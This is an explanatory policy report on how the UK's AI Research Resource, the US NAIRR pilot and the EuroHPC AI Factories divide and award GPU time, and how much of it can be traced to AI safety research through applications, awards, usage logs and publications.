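# Allocating national AI compute and tracking its use for AI safety

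## Shared national compute: machines, units and records

National AI compute is computing capacity that a government pays for, or persuades companies to donate, and offers to researchers and firms, usually free. "Compute" means time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Most of these are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many small calculations at once. A large model needs hundreds or thousands working together, and few universities can buy a machine of that size. The UK has the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the US has the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), and the European Union and its partner states have the EuroHPC AI Factories.

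The usual argument for public compute is that it widens access. The British government's guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, cites an "acute under-provision" of specialised public compute for AI research as the reason for providing it. DSIT's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026), a press release from the UK science department, described AIRR as free access to computing that usually only the biggest technology companies have. FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* reports that American senators made the same argument for NAIRR and also cited rivalry with China. European officials speak of strategic autonomy. These aims don't always favour the same users, since wide access suggests many small awards, while national competitiveness may suggest a few very large ones.

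Safety research (work to understand, test or reduce the risks of AI systems) uses the same machines. Knowing how much compute it gets would let outsiders check whether governments that talk about AI risk also put resources into this research. It would also help funders see whether safety researchers lack machine time or something else, such as staff. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) lists "AI interpretability, security, and trust" among NAIRR's four goals, but that doesn't show how much compute such work receives.

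### The UK's AI Research Resource

AIRR began with two supercomputers. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which joins a conventional processor to a GPU. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) funds it and the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing runs it, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, is much smaller, with 1,024 Intel GPUs. The June 2026 guidance puts government investment in the two clusters at about £350 million by 2030. It lists the operators and the funding but no legal owner for the hardware. The operator matters more than the owner for tracing use, because the operator's software counts the hours.

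Control over who gets the time sits elsewhere. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder, runs most of the application routes, and the department sets the policy behind them. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), which asked organisations whether they would be willing and able to host a planned £750 million AIRR machine, ahead of any formal selection, spells out the division: the host will run the site, while the department keeps responsibility for the access policy. The first phase of that machine should open in early 2028. DSIT also plans an AIRR cloud service. (Later documents of 2026 name the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, BIST, in DSIT's place.)

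Cambridge's newest machine is Zenith. In January 2026 DSIT announced £36 million to raise AIRR capacity at Cambridge sixfold by the spring. The University of Cambridge, which designed and operates Zenith, officially launched it in June. AMD and Dell helped to build the machine, and DSIT and UKRI funded it. Early access began in August, according to the university's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*. The trade publication Capacity reported that two Zenith systems ranked 67th and 68th in the June TOP500, the international ranking of supercomputers.

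Dawn's status is less clear. On 25 August the government's page *AI Research Resource* (2026) still offered access through Isambard-AI and Dawn. By mid-November the page listed Isambard-AI and Zenith, with no notice that Dawn had closed. UKRI's call for small projects, *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, also names Zenith instead of Dawn. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, found Dawn still in the November TOP500, at 117th, but the ranking records measured speed and doesn't show that new users can get access to the machine.

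Salmon was reporting on a first evaluation of AIRR, which the consultancy London Economics wrote for BIST. The consultancy counted 414 projects from 43 universities and found that capacity had met demand during the period covered. It warned, however, that demand was starting to strain capacity, in particular because of further allocations through Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund that gives start-ups compute as well as investment. Scientific Computing World's *Isambard-AI marks first year with 1,000 research projects and major AI breakthroughs* reports 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users for Isambard-AI alone, and DSIT credited Dawn with over 350 projects by January. These counts are hard to compare with the evaluation's because they cover different periods and may define a project differently. None of the counts shows how many hours each project used.

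### The US National AI Research Resource

NAIRR is a pool of resources contributed by federal agencies and companies, with no central supercomputer. NSF launched a pilot in January 2024 with 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners, according to its *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the call for bids to run a new operations centre. The partners give computing time, data, models and software in kind. Contributors of computing systems normally keep running them, so dozens of bodies own the machines and operate them day to day. After 18 months, the pilot had connected over 400 research teams and educators to these resources.

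The NAIRR pilot has lacked a secure legal basis. A federal task force recommended it, President Biden launched it by executive order, and it continued after President Trump revoked that order. Government Executive (2026) reported that it had been due to expire in January 2026. In spring 2026, senators reintroduced the CREATE AI Act, which would establish NAIRR in law. Congress had not passed the bill by September, when MeriTalk described the pilot as continuing without permanent status.

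On 1 September 2026, NSF moved to build a lasting version of the NAIRR pilot by announcing the NAIRR Operations Center, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center leads with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Bruch (2026) reported in San Diego's announcement, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, that the award was $35 million over five years, the maximum sum and term in NSF's call for bids, and that the pilot had by then reached about 900 teams and educators. NSF's announcement gives no figure but lists the center's duties, which are to coordinate resource providers, run the national portal, support and train users, and move suitable functions out of the pilot.

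NSF intended the funding, which averages $7 million a year, to pay for an office. Its call for bids rules out spending the money on buying or operating the machines that researchers use, or on competitions to select which resources join the pool. The centre has 12 months to replace the pilot's website and submit a plan for taking over allocations and user support, and 24 months to complete the transition. On that schedule, the separate pilot teams still handle requests and keep the database of awards in late 2026.

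Two further NSF grants show how widely the hardware will be spread. In August 2026 NSF announced a $100 million programme of State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, starting with up to ten hubs, one per state or region. Universities, philanthropies, states and companies will build and operate the computing, while NSF pays for coordination, workforce development and teacher training. In November the chip company SambaNova (2026) announced that a $5 million NSF award would help enlarge Sagebrush, a system for running trained models at the Texas centre. According to the grant's title, Sagebrush is available to both NAIRR and ACCESS, NSF's older scheme for sharing academic supercomputers, so total hours on Sagebrush would overstate NAIRR's use of it.

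### The EuroHPC AI Factories

Europe's arrangement falls somewhere between the British and American ones. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking is an EU body set up in 2018 and based in Luxembourg. Its board includes the European Commission, 37 participating states and three private members. It acquires supercomputers with pooled European and national money, and national computing centres run them day to day. An AI Factory adds data facilities, training and technical help to one of these machines, so that a small company with a model to train can get computing and support in one place.

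The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *High-Performance Computing* (2026), a set of slides from March, lists 19 selected AI Factories and 13 "antennas", smaller centres that connect users in other countries to the network. The plan includes 15 new AI supercomputers and one major upgrade. Together, the factories and antennas have raised €2.6 billion. The Joint Undertaking expected them to open gradually during 2026, so European capacity late in the year is a mix of new machines and older general-purpose ones such as LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy. The slides give each machine's country but not its owner. Users apply through the Joint Undertaking's access schemes, and those for the AI Factories give priority to start-ups and small firms.

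### What a GPU hour measures

AIRR awards are measured in GPU hours. One GPU hour is one GPU reserved for one hour, whether or not the user's program uses it. Zenith is built from nodes of eight GPUs each, so reserving a whole node for a day uses 8 × 24 = 192 GPU hours.

The same multiplication gives the most that a machine could ever supply. A year has 8,760 hours, and Isambard-AI has 5,448 GPUs:

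5,448 × 8,760 = 47,724,480, or about 47.7 million GPU hours a year.

No machine reaches its ceiling, because operators take nodes down for repairs and upgrades, and the software that queues jobs can't fill every gap between them. If 90 per cent of the hours were usable (an illustrative figure), about 43 million would remain. By comparison, UKRI's entry-level route gives a project at most 10,000 GPU hours, equivalent to using the whole of Isambard-AI for just under two hours, or four or five GPUs without a break for three months. The University of Cambridge's guide gives the number of GPUs in each Zenith node but not the number of nodes, so readers can't do the same calculation for Zenith from the guide alone.

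A ceiling like this is useful for checking other estimates. Salmon also covered a second study for BIST, in which the consultancy Technopolis estimated current UK demand for AI compute at 33 to 40 billion GPU hours a year and found that national programmes meet around 15 per cent of the country's demand for advanced compute. The lower estimate would keep some 3.8 million GPUs running all year. Fifteen per cent of it is about 5 billion GPU hours, roughly a hundred times what Isambard-AI, the UK's most powerful public machine, could deliver in a year with no downtime. The two figures can't both describe the same quantity of hours. The 15 per cent may be a share of survey respondents' usage, and Technopolis cautioned that its survey probably over-represents people who already use national facilities. Multiplying the two figures therefore doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much public compute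 Britain uses.

A more basic difficulty is that an hour on one chip isn't equivalent to an hour on another, because chips differ in speed and memory. Each Zenith GPU has 288 GiB of memory, and a model that fits on one of them may have to be split across several smaller ones, which uses more GPU hours for the same work. Software also affects how much work a team can do in an hour. According to Cambridge's guide, torchrun, a common tool for launching training jobs, currently fails on Zenith when a job spans more than one node. A team that depends on it will get less from its hours there until somebody fixes the fault.

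Technopolis made GPU hours on different machines comparable by converting them to hours on one reference chip, Nvidia's H100. The conversion ratio depends on the job. If chip B finishes a training run limited by arithmetic in half the time chip A needs, 100 hours on B equal 200 on A for that run. For a program limited by memory, the ratio could be three, or one. Published AIRR figures mostly omit this conversion. One UKRI call offered between 50,000 and 150,000 GPU hours on either Dawn or Isambard-AI, from a total budget of 2 million across both, counting an hour on Dawn's Intel GPUs the same as an hour on Isambard-AI's Nvidia GPUs. That may be a sensible way to run a competition, but adding up awards across machines gives the number of hours permitted, which is a poor guide to the amount of computation.

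### The four records a project leaves

A project that wins time on a shared machine leaves records of its application, award and usage and, if the project succeeds, some published output. Different bodies usually hold these records.

| Record | What it contains | Usual holder for AIRR | Usual holder for NAIRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The compute requested and the declared purpose | UKRI, through the AIRR portal | The pilot teams' request system |
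| Award | The allocation | UKRI, with the project's balance at the host university | The pilot teams' database, with a public list of awards and abstracts |
| Usage log | The hours that each account consumed | The university that runs the machine | Each resource provider, with summary figures going to the pilot teams |
| Published output | What the researchers chose to report | Authors and publishers | Authors and publishers |

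Of the four records, only the application is certain to state what the compute is for, and the applicant writes it before the work starts. The award sets an upper limit, which a team may never reach. Only the usage log measures consumption. Zenith tracks usage through project accounts. Outside bodies decide on the allocation, Cambridge gives the project an account with a balance of GPU hours, and each job draws down that balance. The account name and number of hours alone don't show whether a job tested a model for dangerous behaviour or trained a better chatbot.

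Published papers should be traceable to the compute awards that supported them, but often they won't be. Cambridge asks Zenith's users to acknowledge the machine in their papers with a standard sentence that credits the university, Dell, AMD, BIST and two UKRI-funded programmes, AIRR and the National Compute Resource. The sentence includes a grant number for each programme, but those grants paid for the supercomputer itself. It has no place for the project's own reference or the hours the project used, so readers can't trace a paper to its award or tell which of the two programmes provided the time.

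NSF's suggested indicators for the new operations centre include the rise in the share of papers at leading AI conferences that acknowledge NAIRR, as well as users served, geographic reach, patents and start-ups. The centre has to tie its indicators to all four of NAIRR's goals, but none of NSF's suggestions is specific to interpretability, security and trust. An updated plan for collecting these figures is due six months into the award.

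## Dividing capacity between safety, science and industry

How much computing capacity each kind of work gets is decided before any project is recorded. Governments have handled AI safety at this stage in three ways. Britain reserves capacity for a government body that tests AI models. The American pilot began with a call for projects that had safety as its priority theme. Most other calls, including the European ones and Britain's calls for scientists, make no special provision for safety, so safety projects compete under the call's general terms.

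### Britain's reserved tracks

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), a plan to spend up to £2 billion on public computing by 2030, splits AIRR into three tracks. The general track offers short projects to academic, public-sector and business users through a light application process. The second track supports mission-driven research through calls on themes the government chooses, usually with medium or long awards. The third serves the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, and its Sovereign AI Unit, which backs start-ups.

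The department based the tracks on five principles: backing national priorities, preferring "big bets over small wins", moving fast, practising "inclusivity, but not equality", and redirecting compute in a crisis. Anyone who qualifies may apply to AIRR, but the department doesn't intend to divide the hours into small shares for many projects.

AISI's share is for evaluating foundation models (large models that serve many purposes), analysing risks from the most advanced systems, and red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. It helps to keep this work out of the ordinary queue, because a call for proposals that takes months to judge would finish too late if a company lends AISI a model a few weeks before release. AISI may also not want to describe a test for dangerous capabilities to outside reviewers.

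Both bodies decide how to divide their own shares of the compute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wants them to follow their operational needs and remain accountable for how they use it, but its chapter on allocation doesn't require them to publish anything. Other projects give UKRI a statement of purpose, but AISI allocates its own share, so the equivalent statements for its projects probably stay inside AISI.

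The Roadmap's chapter on allocation also doesn't give the size of the guarantee as a percentage or in GPU hours. The 2025 and 2026 AIRR calls don't give AISI's share either. A figure would have to come from AISI, an answer in Parliament or the London Economics evaluation.

In June 2026 the Sovereign AI Unit announced that it was doubling the AIRR compute available to its start-ups. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) gives neither the old amount nor the new one, but it reports over 200 applications in three months for more than 67 million GPU hours. That averages about 335,000 hours per application, and the total is 1.4 times what Isambard-AI could supply in a year without downtime. However, start-ups have little reason to request less than they might use. The extra compute has to come from new machines, idle time or another track's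 allocation. Zenith's arrival that summer may have covered it.

Whether AISI is guaranteed a percentage of AIRR's capacity or a fixed amount matters because AIRR is growing. The department plans to raise its capacity from 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 to 420 by 2030 (one exaFLOP is a quintillion calculations a second). Suppose AISI had 10 per cent of the 2025 total, or 2.1 AI exaFLOPS. A guaranteed percentage would give it 42 by 2030, while a fixed amount would leave it with 2.1, or 0.5 per cent of the total.

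### What a half-idle reserve costs

The size of a reserve is a poor guide to the amount of work done on it. Take an invented case in which a safety institute holds 10 per cent of Isambard-AI and uses half of that:

- reserve: 0.10 × 47,724,480 = 4,772,448 GPU hours a year
- used: 0.50 × 4,772,448 = 2,386,224 GPU hours
- idle: the same again, 2,386,224 GPU hours

The unused half of the safety share would supply 238 projects at the 10,000-hour maximum of UKRI's entry-level route. A minister could truthfully say that 10 per cent of the machine was set aside for safety, even though the usage log would record safety work using only 5 per cent of capacity. If everyone else used all of their 90 per cent, safety would account for 5.3 per cent of the hours used (5 ÷ 95).

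The institute can need the whole reserve even if it uses only half of it on average over a year. Ten per cent of Isambard-AI is about 545 GPUs. Suppose that testing a new model takes all of them for two weeks, or 545 × 24 × 14 = 183,120 GPU hours. On half as many GPUs, the same tests would take about four weeks, and the company might release the model before they finished. Leaving GPUs idle at other times lets the institute test a new model faster when it arrives.

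The machine's operator could recover much of the loss by running other projects on the idle GPUs and stopping them when the institute needs its share back. Borrowers would lose work unless their software saved its progress often. Lending also makes the records harder to interpret. The usage log would list the borrowed hours under the borrowers' accounts, but a report that counted everything run on the reserve would wrongly include jobs such as drug discovery in its total for safety compute.

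### NAIRR's change of theme

The US gave safety priority without setting any capacity aside. In its first call for projects, the NAIRR Pilot emphasised "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" and listed five kinds of research aim:

- testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI systems
- making models more accurate and reliable while controlling bias
- making models more interpretable and better at protecting privacy
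- reducing their vulnerability to adversarial attacks, which are inputs that somebody has designed to make a model fail
- assuring that a model's behaviour matches society's values and obeys safety guarantees

Fit with the theme headed the list of review criteria. The pilot would consider projects in healthcare, the environment, infrastructure and education only "secondarily".

This definition was broad. Most machine-learning researchers try to make models more accurate, so much ordinary AI research could qualify with a little rewording. The call also set no quota for safety research, so if safety researchers had asked for a tenth of the available hours, priority could have got them at most that tenth. Outsiders can use the pilot's public list of awards to count projects that look safety-related, but the call didn't promise to publish the hours awarded.

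The call document is undated, but it must have come out between January 2024, when NSF and its partners started the pilot, and 6 May 2024, when a broader call opened. ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, a page from the supercomputing facility at Argonne National Laboratory, lists thirteen focus areas for the broader call. Eight cut across fields, including AI methods for scientific discovery, open-source foundation models and the training of researchers. The other five cover particular domains, in this order: "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy"; health; farming and infrastructure; manufacturing; and the environment. The broader call also lengthened awards from six months to twelve.

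Safety went from the lead theme to one area among thirteen within about four months. By May, agencies and companies had contributed more machines, and a single theme may no longer have suited the resources available. The later change of administration can't explain the shift, because President Biden was still in office.

NSF is emphasizing scientific discovery in 2026. When it announced the operations center in September, it said the center's purpose was to strengthen the country's capacity for AI research and "AI-enabled scientific discovery". The San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC, 2026) tied the work to the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up science with AI. Interpretability, security and trust remain among NAIRR's goals, so safety researchers still have a reason to apply, but they no longer have the advantage they had in the first call.

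### Calls that leave safety out

Isambard-AI was also classed as safety research at first. *Second Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (Buckley, 2024), which summarises a progress report from AISI under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute, listed the machine among developments in foundational safety research. The government has since opened it to scientists through calls on other themes. The table sets out three of these calls: the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), its *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) and its *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026.

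| Call | Open to | GPU hours per project | Priority areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Research groups in universities and public bodies | Not stated | Fundamental AI research, especially embodied AI (such as robots); biosciences; materials discovery; defence and national security |
| November 2025 | Universities, research organisations, charities and UK businesses | 200,000 to 1 million | Materials; fusion; medical research; engineering biology; quantum technologies; AI-driven scientific discovery |
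| July 2026 | Researchers and AI developers in any UK organisation that meets the funding rules | 50,000 to 1.4 million | The same six areas |

None of them names AI safety. The 2026 call alone has a budget of up to 8 million GPU hours, about 17 per cent of Isambard-AI's yearly maximum. Five projects of the largest size would use 7 million of those hours.

A safety researcher might still win an allocation. Someone working on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, could have applied to the June 2025 call under fundamental AI research. In 2026 the theme of AI for scientific discovery includes new algorithms and software tools, but assessors score each proposal's fit with the theme, so she would have to present her work as a contribution to discovery. Some compute used for safety would then be recorded under another purpose. Assessors also score ethics and responsible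 research, but that criterion covers how a team manages its own project's risks, so even a fusion project can score well on it.

Safety start-ups have a better chance through the Sovereign AI Unit. Its *Offer Beyond Investment* includes "trust & assurance" among six focus areas. Assurance means checking that a system works as its maker claims. The government sees the unit as part of its support for such firms. When a member of the House of Lords asked in February 2026 what the government was doing for AI assurance and security, the minister cited the unit's budget of up to £500 million (Parallel Parliament, *New Businesses*, 2026). The unit looks for strategic relevance, a path to growth, technical quality and a real need for compute. A university team or charity that studies AI risks and has nothing to sell doesn't fit that description, so it is left with the general track and its small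 entry-level awards.

### EuroHPC's ceilings

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (JU) has published percentages, but they apply only to the share of each machine that it controls. According to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, that share is 35 per cent of the capacity of its smaller, "petascale" systems and up to 50 per cent of the larger "pre-exascale" ones.

The Joint Undertaking added new access modes in April 2025 (EuroCC, *EuroHPC JU big announcement for Europe's AI ecosystem*, 2025). EuroHPC JU's June slides, *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025), cap industrial innovation at 30 per cent of EuroHPC's share of access time and AI in science at 25 per cent. Wood repeated both figures in October in *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (2025). EuroHPC JU's March slides, *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026), keep the same access modes but omit the percentages. The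 stated ceiling for industrial innovation was therefore 30 per cent in late 2025 and may still be.

Thirty per cent of a share is much less than 30 per cent of a supercomputer. If the Joint Undertaking applied its ceilings evenly across its machines, industrial users could have at most:

- 0.30 × 0.50 = 15 per cent of a pre-exascale machine
- 0.30 × 0.35 = 10.5 per cent of a petascale machine

Unlike AISI's reserve, a ceiling does not guarantee any group computing time. It stops companies from crowding out scientists, but companies will get little time if few of them apply. If industry and AI science both reached their limits, 45 per cent of EuroHPC's share would remain for its other access modes, mainly conventional scientific computing such as simulation.

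Small companies may get computing time outside these ceilings. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150*, in force since January 2026, allows member states to lend the Joint Undertaking uncommitted time on their own part of the AI Factories. Its preamble reserves that time primarily for start-ups and other small firms.

Neither AI mode mentions safety. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) covers work on "ethical" AI, machine learning and foundation models. Its criteria are excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. Ethical AI overlaps with safety, but the term often refers to fairness and privacy more than to dangerous capabilities or loss of control. A company may use this call only if it takes part in an EU-funded research project. Other companies have to apply through the industrial modes, whatever they study.

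Under the 2025 policy, projects that already have EU research funding skip further evaluation in the science mode and take priority. A safety team with a grant from Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, could therefore get compute ahead of a team with a better proposal but no grant. In that case, the grant panel has in effect decided who gets the compute.

The Joint Undertaking can also give computing time to a named initiative. EuroHPC JU's *Documents* lists a board decision from October 2026 that selects Destination Earth, an EU project to build a digital model of the planet, for access in 2027 and 2028. A safety institute could be given access in the same way.

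### The right to pause a project

UK award holders can have their access paused even after capacity has been divided. Applicants to the 2026 open access call accept that UKRI and BIST may do this to make room for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements". The UK government promises as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling, but its guidance sets no minimum notice and no maximum length for a pause.

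This clause goes further than the crisis principle in the Roadmap, for which the department gave public health threats and security scenarios as examples, because a "high priority" project needn't be urgent. Read literally, the clause would let the two bodies stop a university's cancer research to make room for a start-up's training run.

Safety researchers could gain or lose when the government reassigns compute. If a newly released model turned out to be good at cyber-attacks, the government could clear part of Isambard-AI for AISI's tests. But an academic safety project on the same machine would have no protection if officials ranked other work higher.

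A pause also makes usage records misleading. Suppose a team has 600,000 GPU hours for twelve months, plans to use 50,000 a month, and loses two months to a pause. The call also imposes usage quotas over a project's lifetime, so the team may be unable to catch up by running twice as many jobs afterwards. If it gets no extension, it finishes with 500,000 hours used. Anyone comparing the award with the usage log would see a sixth of the allocation unused and might blame poor planning. They would need a separate record of the pause to interpret the gap correctly.

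### Strategic allocation or open competition

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology makes the fullest case for strategic allocation. It argues that Britain's older methods were slow and fragmented and favoured "high throughput rather than high impact". Thousands of routine jobs can keep a machine full while a project that needs a thousand GPUs at once is still waiting. The department would rather choose national aims and concentrate computing hours on them. Sovereign AI applies the argument to industry, saying that compute is among the most powerful kinds of help a government can give a start-up, short of buying shares in it. The EU's member states have also leaned towards strategic allocation. According to EU Reporter, the Council's position on the AI Factories included special access conditions and dedicated access for start-ups and small firms.

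Open scientific competition for computing time has a longer history in Europe. From 2010 PRACE, a partnership that gave researchers access to Europe's large computers, chose projects by competitive peer review, and EuroHPC JU took over that process at the end of 2022. According to its access page, which dates from about 2024, any European organisation doing open science can apply and "no privileged access is foreseen". A call without a theme leaves room for work that no ministry has thought of, which matters because officials are badly placed to predict which field will produce the next important result. Judging applicants by common criteria also makes favouritism easier to spot. However, review is slow, taking four months in EuroHPC's Regular mode and six in its Extreme Scale mode, against one month in the AI science mode.

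In practice, the programmes mix the two. In Britain's 2026 call, the government picks the subjects and researchers judge the proposals within them. EuroHPC kept its peer-reviewed access modes when it added quick ones for industry.

How well strategic allocation serves safety research depends on the government's list of priorities. Britain's list guarantees time to AISI but leaves very little for safety researchers elsewhere, who may be better placed to check AISI's work or to study questions that a government body would avoid. Open competition doesn't depend on such a list, but a careful test that finds nothing wrong with a model is hard to present as innovation. A modest reserve for independent safety researchers, with outside experts choosing the projects, would deal with both problems, but none of the calls described here includes one.

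The division matters more as the machines fill up. London Economics found that AIRR's capacity had met demand. While that remains true, a safety project outside the priority themes may lose little, provided some route will accept it. The 67 million hours requested from Sovereign AI suggest that demand could quickly exceed supply, and the shares would then determine which projects go without compute.

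## Choosing which projects get machine time

Once a government has divided its capacity, the way projects are chosen depends on the programme and the size of the request. EuroHPC serves small industrial users in the order they apply. UKRI's staff give small British requests a light review. NAIRR sends proposals to independent reviewers, then looks for a machine with room for the successful ones. The largest requests in Britain and Europe usually go through competitions. AISI and other holders of reserved capacity choose their own projects without going through these processes.

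The table lists the main routes. Most figures come from the programmes' own guidance. The length of EuroHPC's Large Scale awards comes from Bayern Innovativ (2025), Bavaria's innovation agency, and the decision time for the science mode comes from *How to access European supercomputers in 2026* by IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre. AIRR's Innovator and open access calls have closed, and the Rapid Access terms date from November 2025.

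| Route | GPU hours per project | Duration | Time to decision or access | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC Playground | Small amounts | 1 to 3 months | 2 working days | Order of arrival |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 | 1 to 3 months | 4 working days | Order of arrival |
| EuroHPC Large Scale | Over 50,000 | 3, 6 or 12 months | Two deadlines a month | Expert panel |
| EuroHPC AI for science | Fixed amounts | 6 months | 1 month after deadline | Peer review, then order of arrival |
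| AIRR Gateway | 10,000 | 3 months | About 1 month | Light review, tiers, partial draw |
| AIRR Rapid Access | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | Up to 2 months | Light review |
| AIRR Innovator | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | Start 31 to 56 days after deadline | Peer review, tiers, partial draw |
| AIRR open access | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | Start at least 38 days after deadline | Applicants review each other, tiers, partial draw |
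| NAIRR Start-Up | Capped | Up to 3 months | 2 weeks | Short review |
| NAIRR research | The applicant's estimate, subject to review | Up to 12 months | Up to 3 months, then 1 to 3 weeks of set-up | Peer review, then matching |

### First come, first served

The quickest route is EuroHPC's Playground, for start-ups, small firms and newcomers. According to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025), staff check that the applicant is eligible and the work technically suitable, and can grant access within two working days. They take applications in the order they arrive and don't compare projects. Fast Lane works the same way for firms that already know how to use a supercomputer. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* sets a limit of 50,000 GPU hours and an approval time of four working days.

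A queue like this works well when a machine has spare hours. When hours are short, it gives an advantage to firms that hear about the route early and have an application ready, and staff can't hold time back for a better project that might arrive next week.

An AI safety start-up would do as well here as any other firm, because nobody ranks its subject against drug discovery. A university group can't use either route, since EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* limit the industrial calls to industry. The short application also records little about each project. A firm has to show that its proposal is relevant to the call, but it may be able to do that by describing the model it wants to train without saying what the model is for. A later search of these applications for safety work could easily miss some.

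Academics use the AI for science mode, in which peer reviewers decide whether a proposal is good enough and EuroHPC JU then awards time in order of arrival. For a similar call in 2024, EuroHPC JU (2024) set the pass mark at 3 out of 5 on each of three criteria and 10 out of 15 overall. If 100,000 GPU hours remain and two teams each want all of them, a team that applied on Monday and scored 10 gets the hours ahead of a team that applied on Tuesday and scored 15.

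This helps unfashionable subjects, even though it looks perverse. A safety proposal has to pass but doesn't have to beat a popular one, and applicants can improve their chances by submitting early in the roughly two-month cycle.

A panel of experts compares applications from firms that want more than 50,000 hours. But EuroHPC JU lets projects skip this evaluation and gives them priority if they have awards from the accelerator challenges of the European Innovation Council, an EU funder of start-ups.

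### Light review for small requests

A British researcher who is new to supercomputers would normally start with Gateway, through which UKRI offers 10,000 GPU hours. UKRI runs the Gateway team with BIST, and one team member reviews each application. The reviewer considers how novel the use of AI is, what the project will produce, and how it supports the government's industrial strategy, missions or other policy priorities. The team then sorts applications into three tiers and awards hours once a fortnight, starting with the top tier and giving priority to people who haven't used AIRR before. If there aren't enough hours for everyone in a tier, the team chooses partly at random.

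Gateway was closer to an eligibility check in November 2025, when UKRI asked only whether a project was in scope, whether AIRR would add value to it and whether anyone had raised compliance concerns. The wait has since fallen from a maximum of two months to an estimated one month. But UKRI now limits the hours available on each date according to existing awards and how busy the machines are, so it appears to be rationing even its smallest awards.

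Rapid Access offered small and medium-sized firms twice as many hours, and in November 2025 UKRI applied the same three simple tests to it.

Gateway is probably the easiest British route to machine time for a safety researcher outside government. UKRI's examples of suitable topics include algorithms that resist adversarial attacks or can explain their decisions. For the policy criterion, an applicant may cite any relevant government priority. However, the awards are small. A team that has used over 90 per cent of its award can ask once for another 50 per cent, which takes the total to 15,000 hours, while the 2026 open access call started at 50,000. A university team that needed 30,000 hours had to split the work into separate Gateway projects, each of which must stand alone, or ask for more than it needed through the open access call.

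UKRI bases the top-up on hours used, so a team that has used 9,500 hours because its code is badly written qualifies, while a team that has finished the same work in 5,000 doesn't. The efficient team may not need more time, but any team that wants the extra hours has a reason to run low-value jobs until it passes 90 per cent. If it does, its usage log will overstate how much compute the research required.

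Businesses have to cover part of a project's costs themselves. Under Britain's subsidy rules, compute may make up at most 70 per cent of the eligible costs of a small firm's feasibility study or industrial research. If the award counts as £70,000 of compute, the firm has to cover the other £30,000. The same rules apply to other non-academic organisations doing this kind of work, and UKRI reserved the "fundamental research" category for research organisations. A small safety charity that UKRI doesn't recognise as a research organisation might therefore have to describe its work as a feasibility study or industrial research and pay part of the cost, while a university department would pay nothing for the same work.

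### Review and matching at NAIRR

NAIRR decides whether a project deserves compute before deciding which machine it will use. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. A researcher submits a proposal of up to three pages, and at least two reviewers assess it in rounds held about once a month. They consider the project's fit with NAIRR's focus areas, its readiness and feasibility, the team's experience, its need for NAIRR's resources and its estimated usage. A committee with a representative from every resource provider then assigns the successful projects to machines, and may change the machine or the quantity.

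The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the programme will move a worthy project that is too big for its chosen resource to one that can take it, as far as availability allows. A good project can therefore still get machine time when one system is short of capacity. However, moving projects makes the records harder to compare. A project may request hours on one kind of chip and receive hours on another, so the difference between the two numbers doesn't show how much of the request NAIRR met.

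Researchers who expect the committee to trim their requests have a reason to inflate them. NAIRR's main protection is to make applicants show their arithmetic. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, give an example of a poor request, for 18,000 node hours on a machine with four GPUs in each node:

18,000 × 4 = 72,000 GPU hours

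The applicants justified this request with earlier experiments that had used about 1,000, 500 to 800, 2,000, and 1,500 to 1,800 GPU hours. These add up to at most about 5,600 GPU hours, so the request was almost 13 times as large as the earlier use. The team may have planned many repeat runs, but the proposal doesn't give the number of runs.

A request that the presenters rate as excellent lists 200 training runs across four tasks. An earlier run took about 500 GPU hours. If half the runs use the GPUs, they need 100 × 500 = 50,000 hours, exactly the amount requested. The other half would use a machine with a different type of processor, at an implied but unexplained 250 hours per run.

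Another "excellent" example is a request for access to an OpenAI model, which is billed by the token (a small piece of text). It budgets for 50 million input tokens a month at $5 per million and 75 million output tokens at $15 per million. These cost $250 and $1,125, or $1,375 in total, but the slide gives $1,335. The error is trivial, but it got into a sample answer in a training course on checking sums, so reviewers with many proposals to read will probably miss some errors too.

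Applicants who have no earlier experiments to cite can test their code with a Start-Up award, which takes about two weeks to get. Such tests address inflated requests better than closer reading of applications does, because applicants can measure how much compute they need instead of guessing.

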